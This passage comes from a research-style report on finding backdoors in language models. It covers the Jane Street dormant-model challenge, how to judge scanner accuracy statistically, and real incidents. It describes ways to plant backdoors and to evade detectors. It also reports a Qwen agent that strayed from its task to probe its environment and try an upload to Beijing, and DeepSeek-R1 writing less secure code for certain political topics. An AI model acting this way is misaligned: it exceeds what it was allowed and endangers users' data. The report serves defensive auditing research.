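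### Three wrong triggers

Kruger, the contestant who later estimated the number of entrants, claimed in March to have found triggers for all three large models. *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) lists them as "Current date: October 2025", "You are Edward Earth." and "You are The Dormant One."

Kruger's evidence looked strong. Over six weeks, Kruger had recorded more than 5,000 responses, analysed the weights on rented computers and had five AI models debate the findings. Each large model normally refused to write "I hate you" a hundred times, but complied when its supposed trigger was in the system prompt. One supposed trigger was the date October 2025, and Kruger found that six other months of 2025 and October in three other years had no effect. Another contestant replied that Kruger had completely solved the challenge.

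When Jane Street published the answers, Kruger wrote "I was wrong, on all three." None of the phrases was related to a backdoor. Kruger now thinks the models were adopting whatever role or setting the system prompt suggested, as DeepSeek-V3 tends to do without any backdoor. Jane Street reported that similar things had misled many entrants, including jailbreaks, German text from the third model, and the way DeepSeek models identify as Claude when given the prompt "hello claude".

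Kruger's controls changed the trigger but not the model. They showed that the effect was repeatable and specific, but an ordinary model can also have repeatable, specific effects. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes one that nobody had planted, though it looks almost exactly like the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*. When asked for a function that checks a login, the first large model normally compared hashed passwords, which is the safer method. With "Current year: 2025." in the system prompt, it compared plain text instead. It did the same with 2020, 2024 and 2030, but not with 2026. Removing the colon stopped the effect, but "Hello." and "Current time: 12:34." also produced it.

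A long search will almost certainly produce such accidents. If one irrelevant prompt in a thousand switches a clean model from refusing to complying, a search through 5,000 prompts will find about five false triggers. An auditor can estimate that rate by running the same search on the original model. Kruger noticed that the original DeepSeek-V3 wrote a hacking tool without any trigger, and rightly set that result aside, but didn't report the same check for "I hate you".

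Comparing a model with a clean one can show that a behaviour is new, but the auditor still has to work out whether it is the one that matters. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* concluded that the hidden outputs of the large models were endless repetitions of "ODE", "Secret" and "REF", and found strings that produced them. It also looked for strings that would produce one model's word in another model, or any of the words in the original DeepSeek-V3, and found none that worked reliably. These were sensible controls, but the answer for the first model, which the paper had called uncertain, was still wrong. The repetitions may be side effects of the training that planted the backdoors.

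Kruger found out about the mistake because Jane Street had an answer key. An auditor of a real suspect model doesn't have one, and might well stop looking after finding a convincing false trigger.

### How contestants made progress

The successful approaches mostly started from the difference between the suspect's weights and those of its public base model. For the warm-up, contestants exaggerated that difference:

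$$
W(\alpha) = W_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,\Delta W
$$

At α = 0 the model is the clean base model, and at α = 1 it is the suspect model. When α reached about 5, the model began to write out the golden ratio with no trigger in the prompt, as both *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* and *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* report. At α = 10, it produced mostly gibberish.

This is the closest thing in the contest to a true provocation test. The auditor doesn't have to guess the trigger or the output, but does need the base model, whose responses to the same prompts provide a natural comparison. Someone also has to recognise that the strange output comes from a backdoor rather than from damage to the model.

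The contestants then used the golden ratio to find the trigger. One tried other famous constants and soon arrived at π. The two friends used GCG, the gradient search that failed in the experiments by Hughes and colleagues, to look for strings that made the model write the golden ratio. The search started from random tokens and arrived at strings such as "Pi one" and "(pi extraordinarily". It probably worked here because the friends knew the exact output and a normal model almost never writes it.

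Other methods did less well on the warm-up. The friends adapted the search for recurring strings that Microsoft's scanner uses, but it produced no working candidates. They also built a probe from generic questions about honesty, as Anthropic had, but meaningless strings set it off about as well as the triggers they believed were real.

On the large models, a different analysis of the weights succeeded. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into simple patterns, ordered by strength:

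$$
\Delta W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}
$$

In each pattern, v is the input direction that the change responds to, u is what the change adds to the output when that direction is present, and s is the strength. A contestant can take the v with the largest s and compare it with the list of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary. The closest tokens suggest what fine-tuning trained the layer to respond to.

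In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, a contestant reports spending about a month on prompts and activations without success before examining the changes to the first large model on the last day of the contest. A map comparing the changes across layers showed that they were similar in layers 3, 4 and 5. In all three, the top tokens were variants of "O" and ".O". The contestant gave the tokens to Gemini, which suggested the Game of Life after a few rounds. Claude and ChatGPT were given similar lists but didn't suggest it.

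The confirmation was much better than Kruger's. Given a bare three-by-three grid, the model listed every cell with its number of living neighbours and then drew the correct next position. It did the same with a second grid. It did not do this when the words "Solve this:" came first or when the grid used X instead of O, and the second large model did not recognise the grid. A model merely playing along with a prompt would have no reason to do a specific calculation that nobody had asked for.

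Three contestants ran much the same calculation on this model, and each reached a different conclusion. Kruger's list also contained many full stops and Os, but Kruger dismissed them as common tokens and picked out "October", which led to the false date trigger. The two friends saw a theme of clean energy in the tokens from several of the later layers. The tool-to-agent gap therefore also occurs when people use the tools.

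Kruger has since argued that exaggerating the weight difference would have revealed the Game of Life without any guessing, but the friends' results are evidence against that. When they tried it on the large models, they got text in several languages, and when they exaggerated only some of the matrices, they got the repeated words. Jane Street had changed a different part of the network in the large models than in the warm-up, which may be why the method didn't carry over.

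Nobody has explained why the search for triggers failed in the other two large models. The same analysis showed one contestant a prominent marker for the start of the assistant's turn in both models and led the contestant to suspect that tools were involved, but it did not reveal a trigger. The contestants had full weights, the correct base model and several weeks to work, which is more than many auditors will have. They also knew that each model had a backdoor.

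## How accurate are the detectors, and what does a result mean?

Unlike the Jane Street contestants, someone who scans a downloaded model doesn't know whether it has a backdoor, and has to decide how far to trust the scanner. Doctors have the same problem with diagnostic tests, and what they have learned about judging them applies to scanners.

### Small samples

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried Microsoft's scanner, which reconstructs triggers from text that the suspect model leaks, on 13 clean models and got no false alarms. The true false-alarm rate could still be substantial. If the scanner wrongly flags a share f of clean models, all 13 pass with probability (1 − f)^13. This probability falls to 5% when

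$$
f = 1 - 0.05^{1/13} \approx 0.21
$$

With 95% confidence, the false-alarm rate is at most about 21%, so the specificity is at least 79%. The table gives similar ranges for other results, including those of Bulut, whose AI reviewer reads a one-page summary of a model's weight changes.

| Test | Result | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner, "I HATE YOU" models | 36 of 41 detected | 88% | 74–96% |
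| Microsoft's scanner, clean models | 0 of 13 flagged | 0% | up to 21% |
| Bulut's reviewer, main backdoor | 40 of 47 detected | 85% | 72–94% |
| Bulut's reviewer, clean models | 7 of 320 flagged | 2.2% | 0.9–4.5% |
| Bulut's reviewer, larger model with the backdoor | 9 of 9 detected | 100% | at least 72% |
| Bulut's reviewer, larger clean model | 0 of 27 flagged | 0% | up to 11% |

To show that a scanner flags fewer than 1% of clean models, researchers would have to test about 300 of them without a false alarm. To show a rate below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000.

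These ranges account only for chance, and they assume that the test models are independent examples of what an auditor will meet. Bullwinkel and colleagues' 41 backdoored models all respond to the same tag with the same sentence, and 39 come from 13 training set-ups, each repeated with three random seeds. The range of 74–96% is therefore a fair guide to how the scanner would do on more models of this kind, but it gives very little information about how the scanner would do on other triggers.

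### How many positives are real?

Suppose a scanner has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 99%, and one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. Among 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor, and the scanner flags 88 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 clean models, which is 999. Only 88 of the 1,087 flagged models, or about 8%, have a backdoor. If the specificity is 79%, the lowest value consistent with the results from the 13 clean models, the scanner flags about 21,000 clean models, and only 0.4% of the flagged models have a backdoor.

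In general, if S is the sensitivity, C the specificity and π the share of models with a backdoor, the chance that a positive result is right is

$$
\text{PPV} = \frac{S\pi}{S\pi + (1-C)(1-\pi)}
$$

The next table applies this formula to a sensitivity of 88%. The last column shows the probability that a model has a backdoor despite a negative result.

| Models with a backdoor | Real positives, specificity 99% | Real positives, specificity 79% | Chance of a backdoor after a negative, specificity 99% |
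|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 4% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 32% | 1.3% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 81% | 11% |

Nobody knows which row applies to the models people download, and scanning a whole repository wouldn't necessarily settle it. If a scanner with a specificity anywhere from 79% to 100% flagged 1% of the models, those flags could all be false alarms or all be correct. Measuring the share of affected models requires knowing the scanner's false-alarm rate to within a margin smaller than that share.

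An auditor can still do better than a blind guess. A model that came from an anonymous account and has already behaved oddly belongs in a lower row than one obtained directly from a large developer. WHO applies the same reasoning when it advises testing only people at high risk of tuberculosis, because a positive result is more likely to be correct for them.

### Testing again

A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose the auditor runs another scanner with the same accuracy on the 1,087 flagged models. It flags 77 of the 88 backdoored models and only 10 of the 999 clean ones, so about 89% of the remaining positives are real. But the two scans together miss 23 of the 100 backdoored models, compared with 12 for the first scan alone. If both scanners had a specificity of 79%, a model flagged by two independent scans would still have less than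 a 2% chance of containing a backdoor.

According to Ling, Pai and colleagues (2014), in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*, many countries with little tuberculosis give a skin test first, and a blood test only to people who react to it. This works because the BCG vaccine causes many false positives on the skin test but few on the blood test.

A second scanner may repeat the first one's errors. The phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made a clean model's answers unusually alike and almost caused a false alarm in Microsoft's scanner. Any other scanner that looks for uniform answers could make the same mistake. If the second scanner repeated half of the first one's false alarms, only 13% of the models flagged by both would be true positives. A better follow-up is to test the candidate trigger on the suspect model and on a clean version of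 it.

A negative result adds little when a backdoor was already unlikely. In the example, it lowers the chance from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 8,000. A scanner vendor could truthfully say that 99.99% of the models it passes are clean, but the figure would be 99.9% for a program that passed every model without checking it.

The benefit is smaller still if the scanner can't detect some kinds of backdoor. Suppose half of all backdoors respond to a topic rather than a phrase, and the scanner misses all of these. Its overall sensitivity is then 44%, and a negative result lowers the chance that the model has a backdoor only to about 1 in 1,800.

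### Obvious cases and healthy controls

A diagnostic test often looks better in its first studies than in a clinic because researchers choose convenient patients. In a case-control study, they recruit one group of people who certainly have the disease and another who are healthy, whereas most people seen in a clinic fall somewhere in between. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the two groups as "the sickest of the sick" and the "healthiest of the healthy". Severe disease is easy to detect, which inflates sensitivity, and healthy people seldom have other conditions that resemble it, which inflates specificity.

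Lijmer measured the effect in 1999 by analysing 218 evaluations of medical tests. The analysis used the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines sensitivity and specificity in one number:

$$
\text{DOR} = \frac{S/(1-S)}{(1-C)/C}
$$

The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease, divided by the odds in people without it. Studies with a separate control group gave a ratio about three times as high as studies of ordinary clinical patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

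If the imaginary scanner's diagnostic odds ratio were inflated threefold, with the error split equally between sensitivity and specificity, its true sensitivity would be 81% rather than 88%, and its true specificity 98.3% rather than 99%. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the share of positive results that are correct would then fall from 8% to 4.5%.

The size of the effect varies from test to test. For Chagas disease, a parasitic infection, *A Systematic Review of High Quality Diagnostic Tests for Chagas Disease* found an average sensitivity of 96% in weaker studies and 80% in better-designed ones, although the difference could be due to chance. For a genetic test for tuberculosis of the spine, *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* found that leaving out the four studies with separate control groups made little difference. But only five studies remained,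 and their sensitivity could be anywhere from 59% to 92%, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

Case-control studies also can't show what share of positive results will be correct in actual use. As *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* explains, the researchers decide how many sick and healthy people to include, so the study doesn't show how common the disease is among the patients a doctor would test. Bullwinkel and colleagues' main test had 41 backdoored models and 13 clean ones. Every model the scanner flagged had a backdoor, but a real repository is very unlikely to have that mix of models.

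Sometimes this design is the only practical option. In a 2016 conference abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues explain that they used it to assess hearing tests for children starting school because so few of the children have a hearing loss. They would otherwise recommend it only for a test's first evaluation. Both reasons apply to backdoor detectors, since researchers can't collect hundreds of real backdoors planted by other people, and most detectors are still at the stage of a first evaluation.

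### The same design in detector studies

Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 45 of their 47 backdoored models themselves. The triggers were five and eight tokens long, and the largest model had 14 billion weights. In the 39 they trained to write "I HATE YOU", the trigger worked on at least 96% of prompts. These are extreme cases. *ToxScreen* (2026) included larger models, planting backdoors in six models with 1 to 70 billion weights. But some of its backdoors were hardly dormant. The one aimed at refusals succeeded without its trigger up to 45% of the time, depending on the model, which ordinary tests could have revealed.

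Other test models have the same fault. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* describes the traces in its own models as "artificially strong" compared with what realistic training would leave. The traces in its models completely overpowered those of ordinary chat training.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on less typical backdoors. They planted backdoors in small text classifiers in the usual way, but varied how intensively they trained on the poisoned examples. Gentle training used fewer of these examples and smaller steps, and stopped as soon as the backdoor worked 70% of the time. Intense training used larger steps and continued far longer than necessary. Across two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors, each change made the backdoor harder to find in 12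 of the 18 combinations. On one dataset, the detection rate of a method that examines the model's weights fell from 100% to 0%.

Two of the detectors search for a trigger by following gradients, and Yan and colleagues examined one backdoor to see why the search fails. After gentle training, the true trigger worked, but the model was less certain of the attacker's answer, so the trigger didn't stand out. After intense training, the model responded so specifically to the trigger that the gradients at nearby inputs didn't point towards it. An attacker could therefore evade these detectors without knowing how they work, by choosing unusual training settings. The experiments used one small classifier, so they don't show how large the effect is in a chat model.

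Bulut's results also depend on how closely a case resembles the one the method was built for. When the backdoor redirected requests to a different reserved domain, GPT-6 Astra did as well as on the main cases, finding 14 of 16. It found 11 of 16 when the new address was a lookalike of the real one, and did worse on the other kinds of change described earlier. An open-weight reviewer given the same pages found none of the 47 main cases. The 85% sensitivity therefore applies to one backdoor, one kind of page and one reviewer.

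The clean models in these studies are often more ordinary than those in a real repository, which holds many models with strange but innocent training, such as role-playing characters, models that no longer refuse requests, and merges of several others. The harmless decoys in the sandbagging game were a better control, and they fooled the auditors. Bulut also tried a harder control, two sets of 320 clean models trained on the suspicious word without any hidden rule. The reviewer flagged only two in one set and three in the other, but the word hardly ever appeared on these models' pages, so little on them could have misled the reviewer.

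Researchers can also inflate accuracy after the experiment by choosing the threshold that gives the best result. *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe* found this was common in studies of Lyme disease. Bulut avoided it by fixing the threshold and the criteria for success before building the test set.

### A detector tested on one model

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) makes the most striking claim and has several of these weaknesses. It reports 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms and describes its system as the first practical solution to backdoor detection.

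The system converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It averages the embeddings of answers known to be safe and measures how far a new answer lies from that average. It also adds simple questions, such as what 2 + 2 is, and compares the replies with the model's usual ones. The system raises an alarm if either check finds an unusual difference.

Zanbaghi and colleagues tested it on one model with 8 billion weights, which writes "I hate you" after the deployment tag. They used five prompts, on subjects such as photosynthesis, and collected four answers to each with the tag and four without. Because all 40 cases are answers from the same model, the sample size for detecting whether a model has a backdoor is one. The test included no clean model for comparison.

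The researchers also supplied the trigger. All 20 triggered answers contained "I hate you", so searching for that phrase would have found every one, whereas the system caught 17. The researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best score and don't describe testing them on separate answers. Even without that problem, finding no false alarms in 20 safe answers would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 14%. The printed breakdown of results also wrongly lists 20 detections and 17 correct passes, when the stated accuracy figures require 17 and 20.

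Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is small and that they tested only one model and one backdoor. Like a probe, their system may be useful for monitoring a model in use. They also propose using it to check a new model before deployment, but unless the test inputs included the trigger, there would be no drift to measure.

### Estimating accuracy when nobody knows the truth

Researchers who plant backdoors know which of their models have one, unlike tuberculosis researchers, who can't know which healthy people have a latent infection. Tuberculosis researchers therefore use latent class analysis, which estimates the accuracy of imperfect tests from how often they agree.

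Suppose that a group of people take both the skin test and the blood test. If the tests err independently, the share who test positive on both is

$$
P(+,+) = \pi S_1 S_2 + (1-\pi)(1-C_1)(1-C_2)
$$

Here π is the share of people who are infected, and S and C are each test's sensitivity and specificity. The first term counts infected people whom both tests detect, and the second counts uninfected people whom both wrongly flag. The other three combinations of results have similar equations.

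The equations contain five unknowns, but the four shares add up to 1, so the data provide only three independent numbers. Researchers therefore need outside information on at least two of the unknowns, such as a plausible range for the skin test's accuracy from earlier studies. They can also combine groups with different infection rates. If the tests are equally accurate in each group, every extra group adds three numbers and only one unknown.

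Doan, Eisen and colleagues (2017), in *Interferon-gamma release assay for the diagnosis of latent tuberculosis infection*, applied the method to 157 studies and estimated that the QuantiFERON blood test detects only 52% of latent infections in adults with normal immunity. An earlier review had put the test's sensitivity at 70%, but it relied on people who were already ill with tuberculosis. Doan and colleagues think that active disease may produce a stronger immune response, which would make those patients the kind of severe cases that inflate accuracy estimates. They put the skin test's specificity in vaccinated adults at 79%, above the earlier estimate of 59%.

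These estimates depend on the tests making independent errors. Doan and colleagues checked this statistically and found no sign that the errors were related. Ling and colleagues were more cautious, because both tests measure the response of T cells to the same bacterium, and a weak immune system could make both miss an infection. They simulated two tests with shared errors and measured how much the second test improved the estimated probabilities for infected and uninfected people. The true improvement was 0.24, but an analysis that ignored the shared errors put it at 0.41.

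Outside information can be just as misleading if the analyst is too sure of it. When Ling and colleagues fixed the first test's sensitivity at 80% instead of the true 70%, and its specificity at 92.5% instead of 90%, the 95% range for the result never contained the right answer. When they instead allowed a wide range of values centred on the same wrong figures, the 95% range nearly always contained it.

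Ling and colleagues also used the method to decide how to combine the two tests. In a study of Portuguese health workers, many of whom had received BCG after infancy, 532 of 1,218 were positive only on the skin test, and the researchers estimated that most of these results were false alarms. Requiring both tests to be positive would have classified 82% of the workers correctly, compared with 61% using the skin test alone. In India, where people receive the vaccine once at birth, counting a positive on either test worked better and classified 94% correctly. Auditors can likewise require two positives when screening a large repository in which backdoors are rare, and act on either one when there is good reason to suspect a particular model.

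### What it would take to do this for models

Suppose three scanners examine the same 10,000 models, 100 of which have backdoors, and each scanner has a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 99%. The first two scanners agree on about 78 positives. About 77 of these have backdoors, because independent false alarms rarely coincide. The third scanner flags about 68 of the 78, so we can estimate its sensitivity at 87%, close to the true value, without knowing in advance which models have backdoors.

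Suppose we add 100 models with backdoors that respond to a topic, and all three scanners miss every one because they look for fixed phrases. Their agreement hardly changes, so the analysis counts the extra models as clean and still gives a sensitivity of about 88%, when the true figure is 44%. The method therefore needs scanners that work in different ways, for example one that reads weights, one that compares activations and one that searches for triggers.

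Checking whether two scanners miss the same models also requires each scanner's result for every model. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried their own Microsoft scanner, BAIT and ICLScan on many of the same models. They list results for each model only for their own scanner. For BAIT and ICLScan, they give a detection rate for each model family, which generally isn't enough to tell which models were missed by both scanners.

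Planted backdoors avoid all these complications, and researchers know what they planted. But a detector's results on them don't show how well it finds accidental behaviours. Researchers also know only that they planted nothing in the clean models, which may still have hidden behaviours. GPT-6 Astra judged one of 103 unedited public models to be edited, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged two. The researchers counted these as false alarms, which is probably right, but nobody has proved that all 103 are clean.

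### What a scan report should state

A report that says only "no backdoor found" leaves out most of what a reader needs. For Microsoft's scanner, a useful negative report might read like this:

> The scan found no working trigger phrase of up to ten tokens. In tests on 41 models that each had one planted trigger phrase, the scanner detected 36 (88%, 95% range 74–96%). It flagged none of 13 clean models, so its false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. Its sensitivity to topic triggers and accidental behaviours is unknown.

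The report should also state who built the test models, how large they were, and whether the researchers fixed the threshold before seeing the results. If it gives a probability that the model has a backdoor, it should include the assumed rate of backdoors, so that a reader who disagrees can redo the calculation.

After a positive result, the most useful evidence is the candidate trigger, along with how often the suspect model and a clean version of it misbehave with and without that trigger. The auditor should also report how many candidates they tried, because a long search will turn up some striking phrases by chance. The report should identify the exact weights, for example by a checksum, because the result no longer applies once someone trains the model further.

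## Have dormant behaviours been found in models people use?

Nobody knows how common dormant behaviours are in the models people download, and an auditor needs to know this to judge how far to trust a positive scan. Researchers have measured conditional behaviour in some released models, companies have reported incidents that looked like backdoors, and security teams have demonstrated attacks, though a demonstration shows only that an attack is possible.

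The measurements show that released models have conditional behaviours of some kind. Murray and colleagues found accidental ones, such as contradicting a correct sum, in models from several leading companies. Political triggers are easier to look for because an outsider can guess which subjects to test. Researchers have looked for them mostly in Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

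### Political topics

Haselhorst and colleagues tested a Qwen and a DeepSeek model for censorship using activation-matched fine-tuning, which measures unusual activations rather than how often a model refuses. They also describe more direct approaches. Rager and colleagues write the first words of the model's answer so that it continues by listing the topics it avoids, and Cyberey and Evans look for a direction in the activations that separates refusing from complying.

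CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-weight model, refused 45% of the time when asked to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Western models almost always wrote the code. DeepSeek-R1 often wrote a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, sometimes with pieces of code, but then answered with a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model without any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights.

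### Less secure code

CrowdStrike found a less obvious effect in the same study. It gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied one sentence of the system prompt. The plain version described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added details irrelevant to the task, naming a customer, a place or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". There were 121 versions of the sentence, and CrowdStrike ran each combination of task and sentence five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. An AI judge rated the security of each answer from 1 to 5. Checked against a person's ratings of 85 answers, the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

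Without trigger words, 19% of the answers were vulnerable. When the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the baseline. The absolute increase is about eight percentage points.

Each version of the sentence produced only 250 answers. If the baseline also comes from 250, and the answers are independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about 3% of the time. Across 120 comparisons, chance would produce three or four such gaps on average, in either direction. CrowdStrike reports that several phrases had statistically significant effects but doesn't say whether it allowed for the number of comparisons. The result is more convincing than the Tibet figure alone because the phrases that made code less secure included mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, and chance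 would not favour subjects that the Chinese government considers sensitive.

A comparison with other models would be stronger evidence, because an ordinary model might also write somewhat worse code for a control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike tested Western models too, but for code security it published only their rates on prompts without trigger words.

In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for a complete web application, using a prompt about Uyghurs that combined several of the triggers. The model built a working site with a sign-up form and an administrator's page, but it never added a check on who was logged in, so anyone could open the administrator's page and see users' data. When CrowdStrike repeated the request, every version had severe flaws, and 35% stored passwords insecurely. A request for a football fan club's website produced milder flaws.

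CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to explain the effect, but thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained the model to respond negatively to certain subjects. The model could then have learned to associate those subjects with bad conduct in general, including writing insecure code, which would be a form of emergent misalignment. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require the training data or a version of the model from before that training.

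Few of the detectors described earlier would find a behaviour this weak. The Tibet phrase doesn't double the share of insecure answers, so Microsoft's scanner would not flag DeepSeek-R1 even if it were given the exact phrase. An auditor who suspected the phrase would need about 400 answers with it and 400 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### An upload to Beijing

In October 2026, an incident in a widely used model looked to many people like a planted backdoor. Alibaba had released the model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, in August, and people had downloaded it more than three million times (Cornelißen, 2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*). On October 26, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* that the model had tried to send a file to a storage location in Beijing just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no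 tools.

*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes the model's behaviour on a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do a security analyst's job. Its task was to write a rule for detecting a malicious download made with curl, a common file-transfer program. Instead, it listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, read the network settings, and tried to upload a short test string to Alibaba's cloud. The test environment had no internet connection, so no data left it.

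Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, notes that the upload contained only the test string, not the folder listing or the network settings. When Franzen later sent a request to the storage address, Alibaba's service returned a message that no such location existed. The location may have existed during the test, but nobody has shown that it did or who controlled it.

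Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000. When it ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a normal detection rule, so the prompt alone was evidently not enough to set off the upload reliably. Planted backdoors, by contrast, usually work whenever the trigger is present. At a rate of one call in 100,000, an auditor would need about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Constantin reports that a service handling ten million calls a week could have up to 100 cases in that time.

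To look for the cause, Cohere gave the model the beginning of a network command and had it finish the command hundreds of times. In 23–36% of the completions, the model used an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When Cohere added the option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions with a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with an address on Cohere's list of suspicious ones rose from 0.5% to 23%. Critics objected that Cohere had steered the model into the behaviour. Cohere replied that the original attempt happened without this help, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). Both points are right. The follow-up tests show how the model tends to finish a command, but not how often it starts one.

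Many outside researchers thought the upload was left over from training. Companies train agents on practice tasks in simulated computer systems, where a model can learn habits that make no sense elsewhere. The developer Eugene Cheah, whom Franzen quotes, asked whether a Cohere model would deserve the same suspicion if it wrote code pointing back to Cohere's own training systems. Others suggested that the model was generating activity to test its detection rule. That explanation fits less well, because the rule was supposed to detect a download, not an upload.

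Cohere says it can't tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. Its models compete with Alibaba's, so it gains if customers distrust Qwen, but it published its records and a script for reproducing the tests. Bot Mutiny reports that one early sceptic who examined the records found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. Alibaba did not respond to journalists' requests for comment in the days after Cohere's announcement.

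### Sixty-four replays

Three days later, the security company Check Point published its own tests in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). Wes (2026) describes the method in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*. Check Point cut off the recorded session at the point where the upload command contained the test string but not yet a destination, then had the model complete the command 64 times. Since the preceding text was the same each time, the completions could differ only through the randomness in how a model chooses its words.

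The 64 completions named 52 different destinations, so no single one can have appeared more than 13 times (about 20% of the completions). Some looked like local network addresses and some weren't valid addresses. A backdoor built to collect data would presumably send it somewhere its maker controls, so this variety is good evidence that the model doesn't reliably fill in a fixed destination.

Check Point also restarted the session from an earlier step, where the model checks whether the programs curl and wget are available. Swapping the order of the two names changed how often the model then wrote a network command with curl. This sensitivity to a small detail is easier to explain if the model was continuing a familiar pattern of commands than if it was following a deliberate plan to send data to Beijing. It doesn't rule out a planted behaviour, because the backdoors described earlier also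 varied in how they responded to small changes in wording.

The replays leave open how often the model would start an upload on its own. The chance of an upload to a suspicious destination in a new session is a product of three probabilities:

$$
P(\text{command}) \times P(\text{upload} \mid \text{command}) \times P(\text{suspicious destination} \mid \text{upload})
$$

The 64 replays are evidence only about the last of these, and only for one recorded session. Both of Check Point's experiments began after the model had started to use a tool, a limit the company acknowledges. Measuring the whole product would require running the task from the beginning a very large number of times.

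Replays also can't show whether the behaviour was deliberate. A replay measures only how likely the model is to produce certain commands, and either poisoned training data or a habit learned by accident could make them more likely. Running the same recorded session through other companies' models would help, because if those models also filled in addresses on their makers' clouds, an accident of training would be the better explanation. Cohere published no such comparison. The most direct evidence would be Alibaba's training data and practice tasks, which outsiders don't have.

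Wes concludes that the evidence supports an attempted unsafe action but not a backdoor, and advises companies to restrict what the model can do until someone investigates further. That advice doesn't depend on intent, because an accidental upload can also leak data.

### Demonstrations and real attacks

*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) describes how attackers could take over coding agents through poisoned datasets or poisoned copies of a model. This can lead to remote code execution, where an attacker runs commands on someone else's computer. The group works at Microsoft and includes Bullwinkel and Severi, who helped build the company's trigger scanner. The work shows why a backdoor is more dangerous in a coding agent than in a chatbot, since the agent can act on the hidden instruction. The paper demonstrates what an attacker could do but does not estimate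 how many models in public repositories have such a backdoor.

Criminals already use fake models to spread ordinary malware. Rogue Authority's *Poems on Pastebin, miners on Ollama* (2026), an analysis by Claude Opus 5.5, describes a malicious program for Linux computers. Since mid-November, new versions have targeted exposed servers that run Ollama, software for hosting AI models. The program poses as a source of models and sends a fake one, whose file names let it place files outside the model folder. It uses this to install software that mines cryptocurrency on the server. Security analysts call the program a backdoor because it gives an attacker remote access, but a search for trigger phrases wouldn't find it because the harmful part is in code, not in a model's weights.

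Public repositories also contain models with real backdoors in their weights, but in the examples described so far, researchers planted the backdoors and disclosed what they had done. These examples include the two "I HATE YOU" models from Hugging Face on which Microsoft tried its scanner. None of the cases in this section is a confirmed backdoor secretly planted in a released model's weights. DeepSeek-R1's insecure code has a plausible innocent explanation, and the cause of Qwen's upload attempt is unknown.

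### From confirmed cases to a rate

A short list of confirmed cases would not show that planted backdoors are rare. Lelle notes that people often install adapters from public repositories after only a quick check, and Cohere came across Qwen's behaviour during a routine test of something else. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 public models have a backdoor, and that auditors scan a random 1% with a sensitivity of 44%. That is the figure for a good phrase scanner when half of all backdoors are triggered by topics. The auditors would have a 64% chance of finding no backdoors.

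The count also leaves out cases that nobody could confirm. To confirm a planted backdoor, an auditor needs a working trigger and evidence that somebody put the backdoor there on purpose. Without evidence of intent, a planted backdoor can look just like an accident of training, and people may record it as one.

A useful estimate would require a random sample of public models and a scanner of known accuracy. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, researchers using a scanner with 44% sensitivity would have to test about 6,800 models and find no backdoors. With a perfect scanner, 3,000 models would be enough. But researchers know a scanner's sensitivity only for the kinds of backdoor they have planted themselves, so they can't yet say how large the sample should be.
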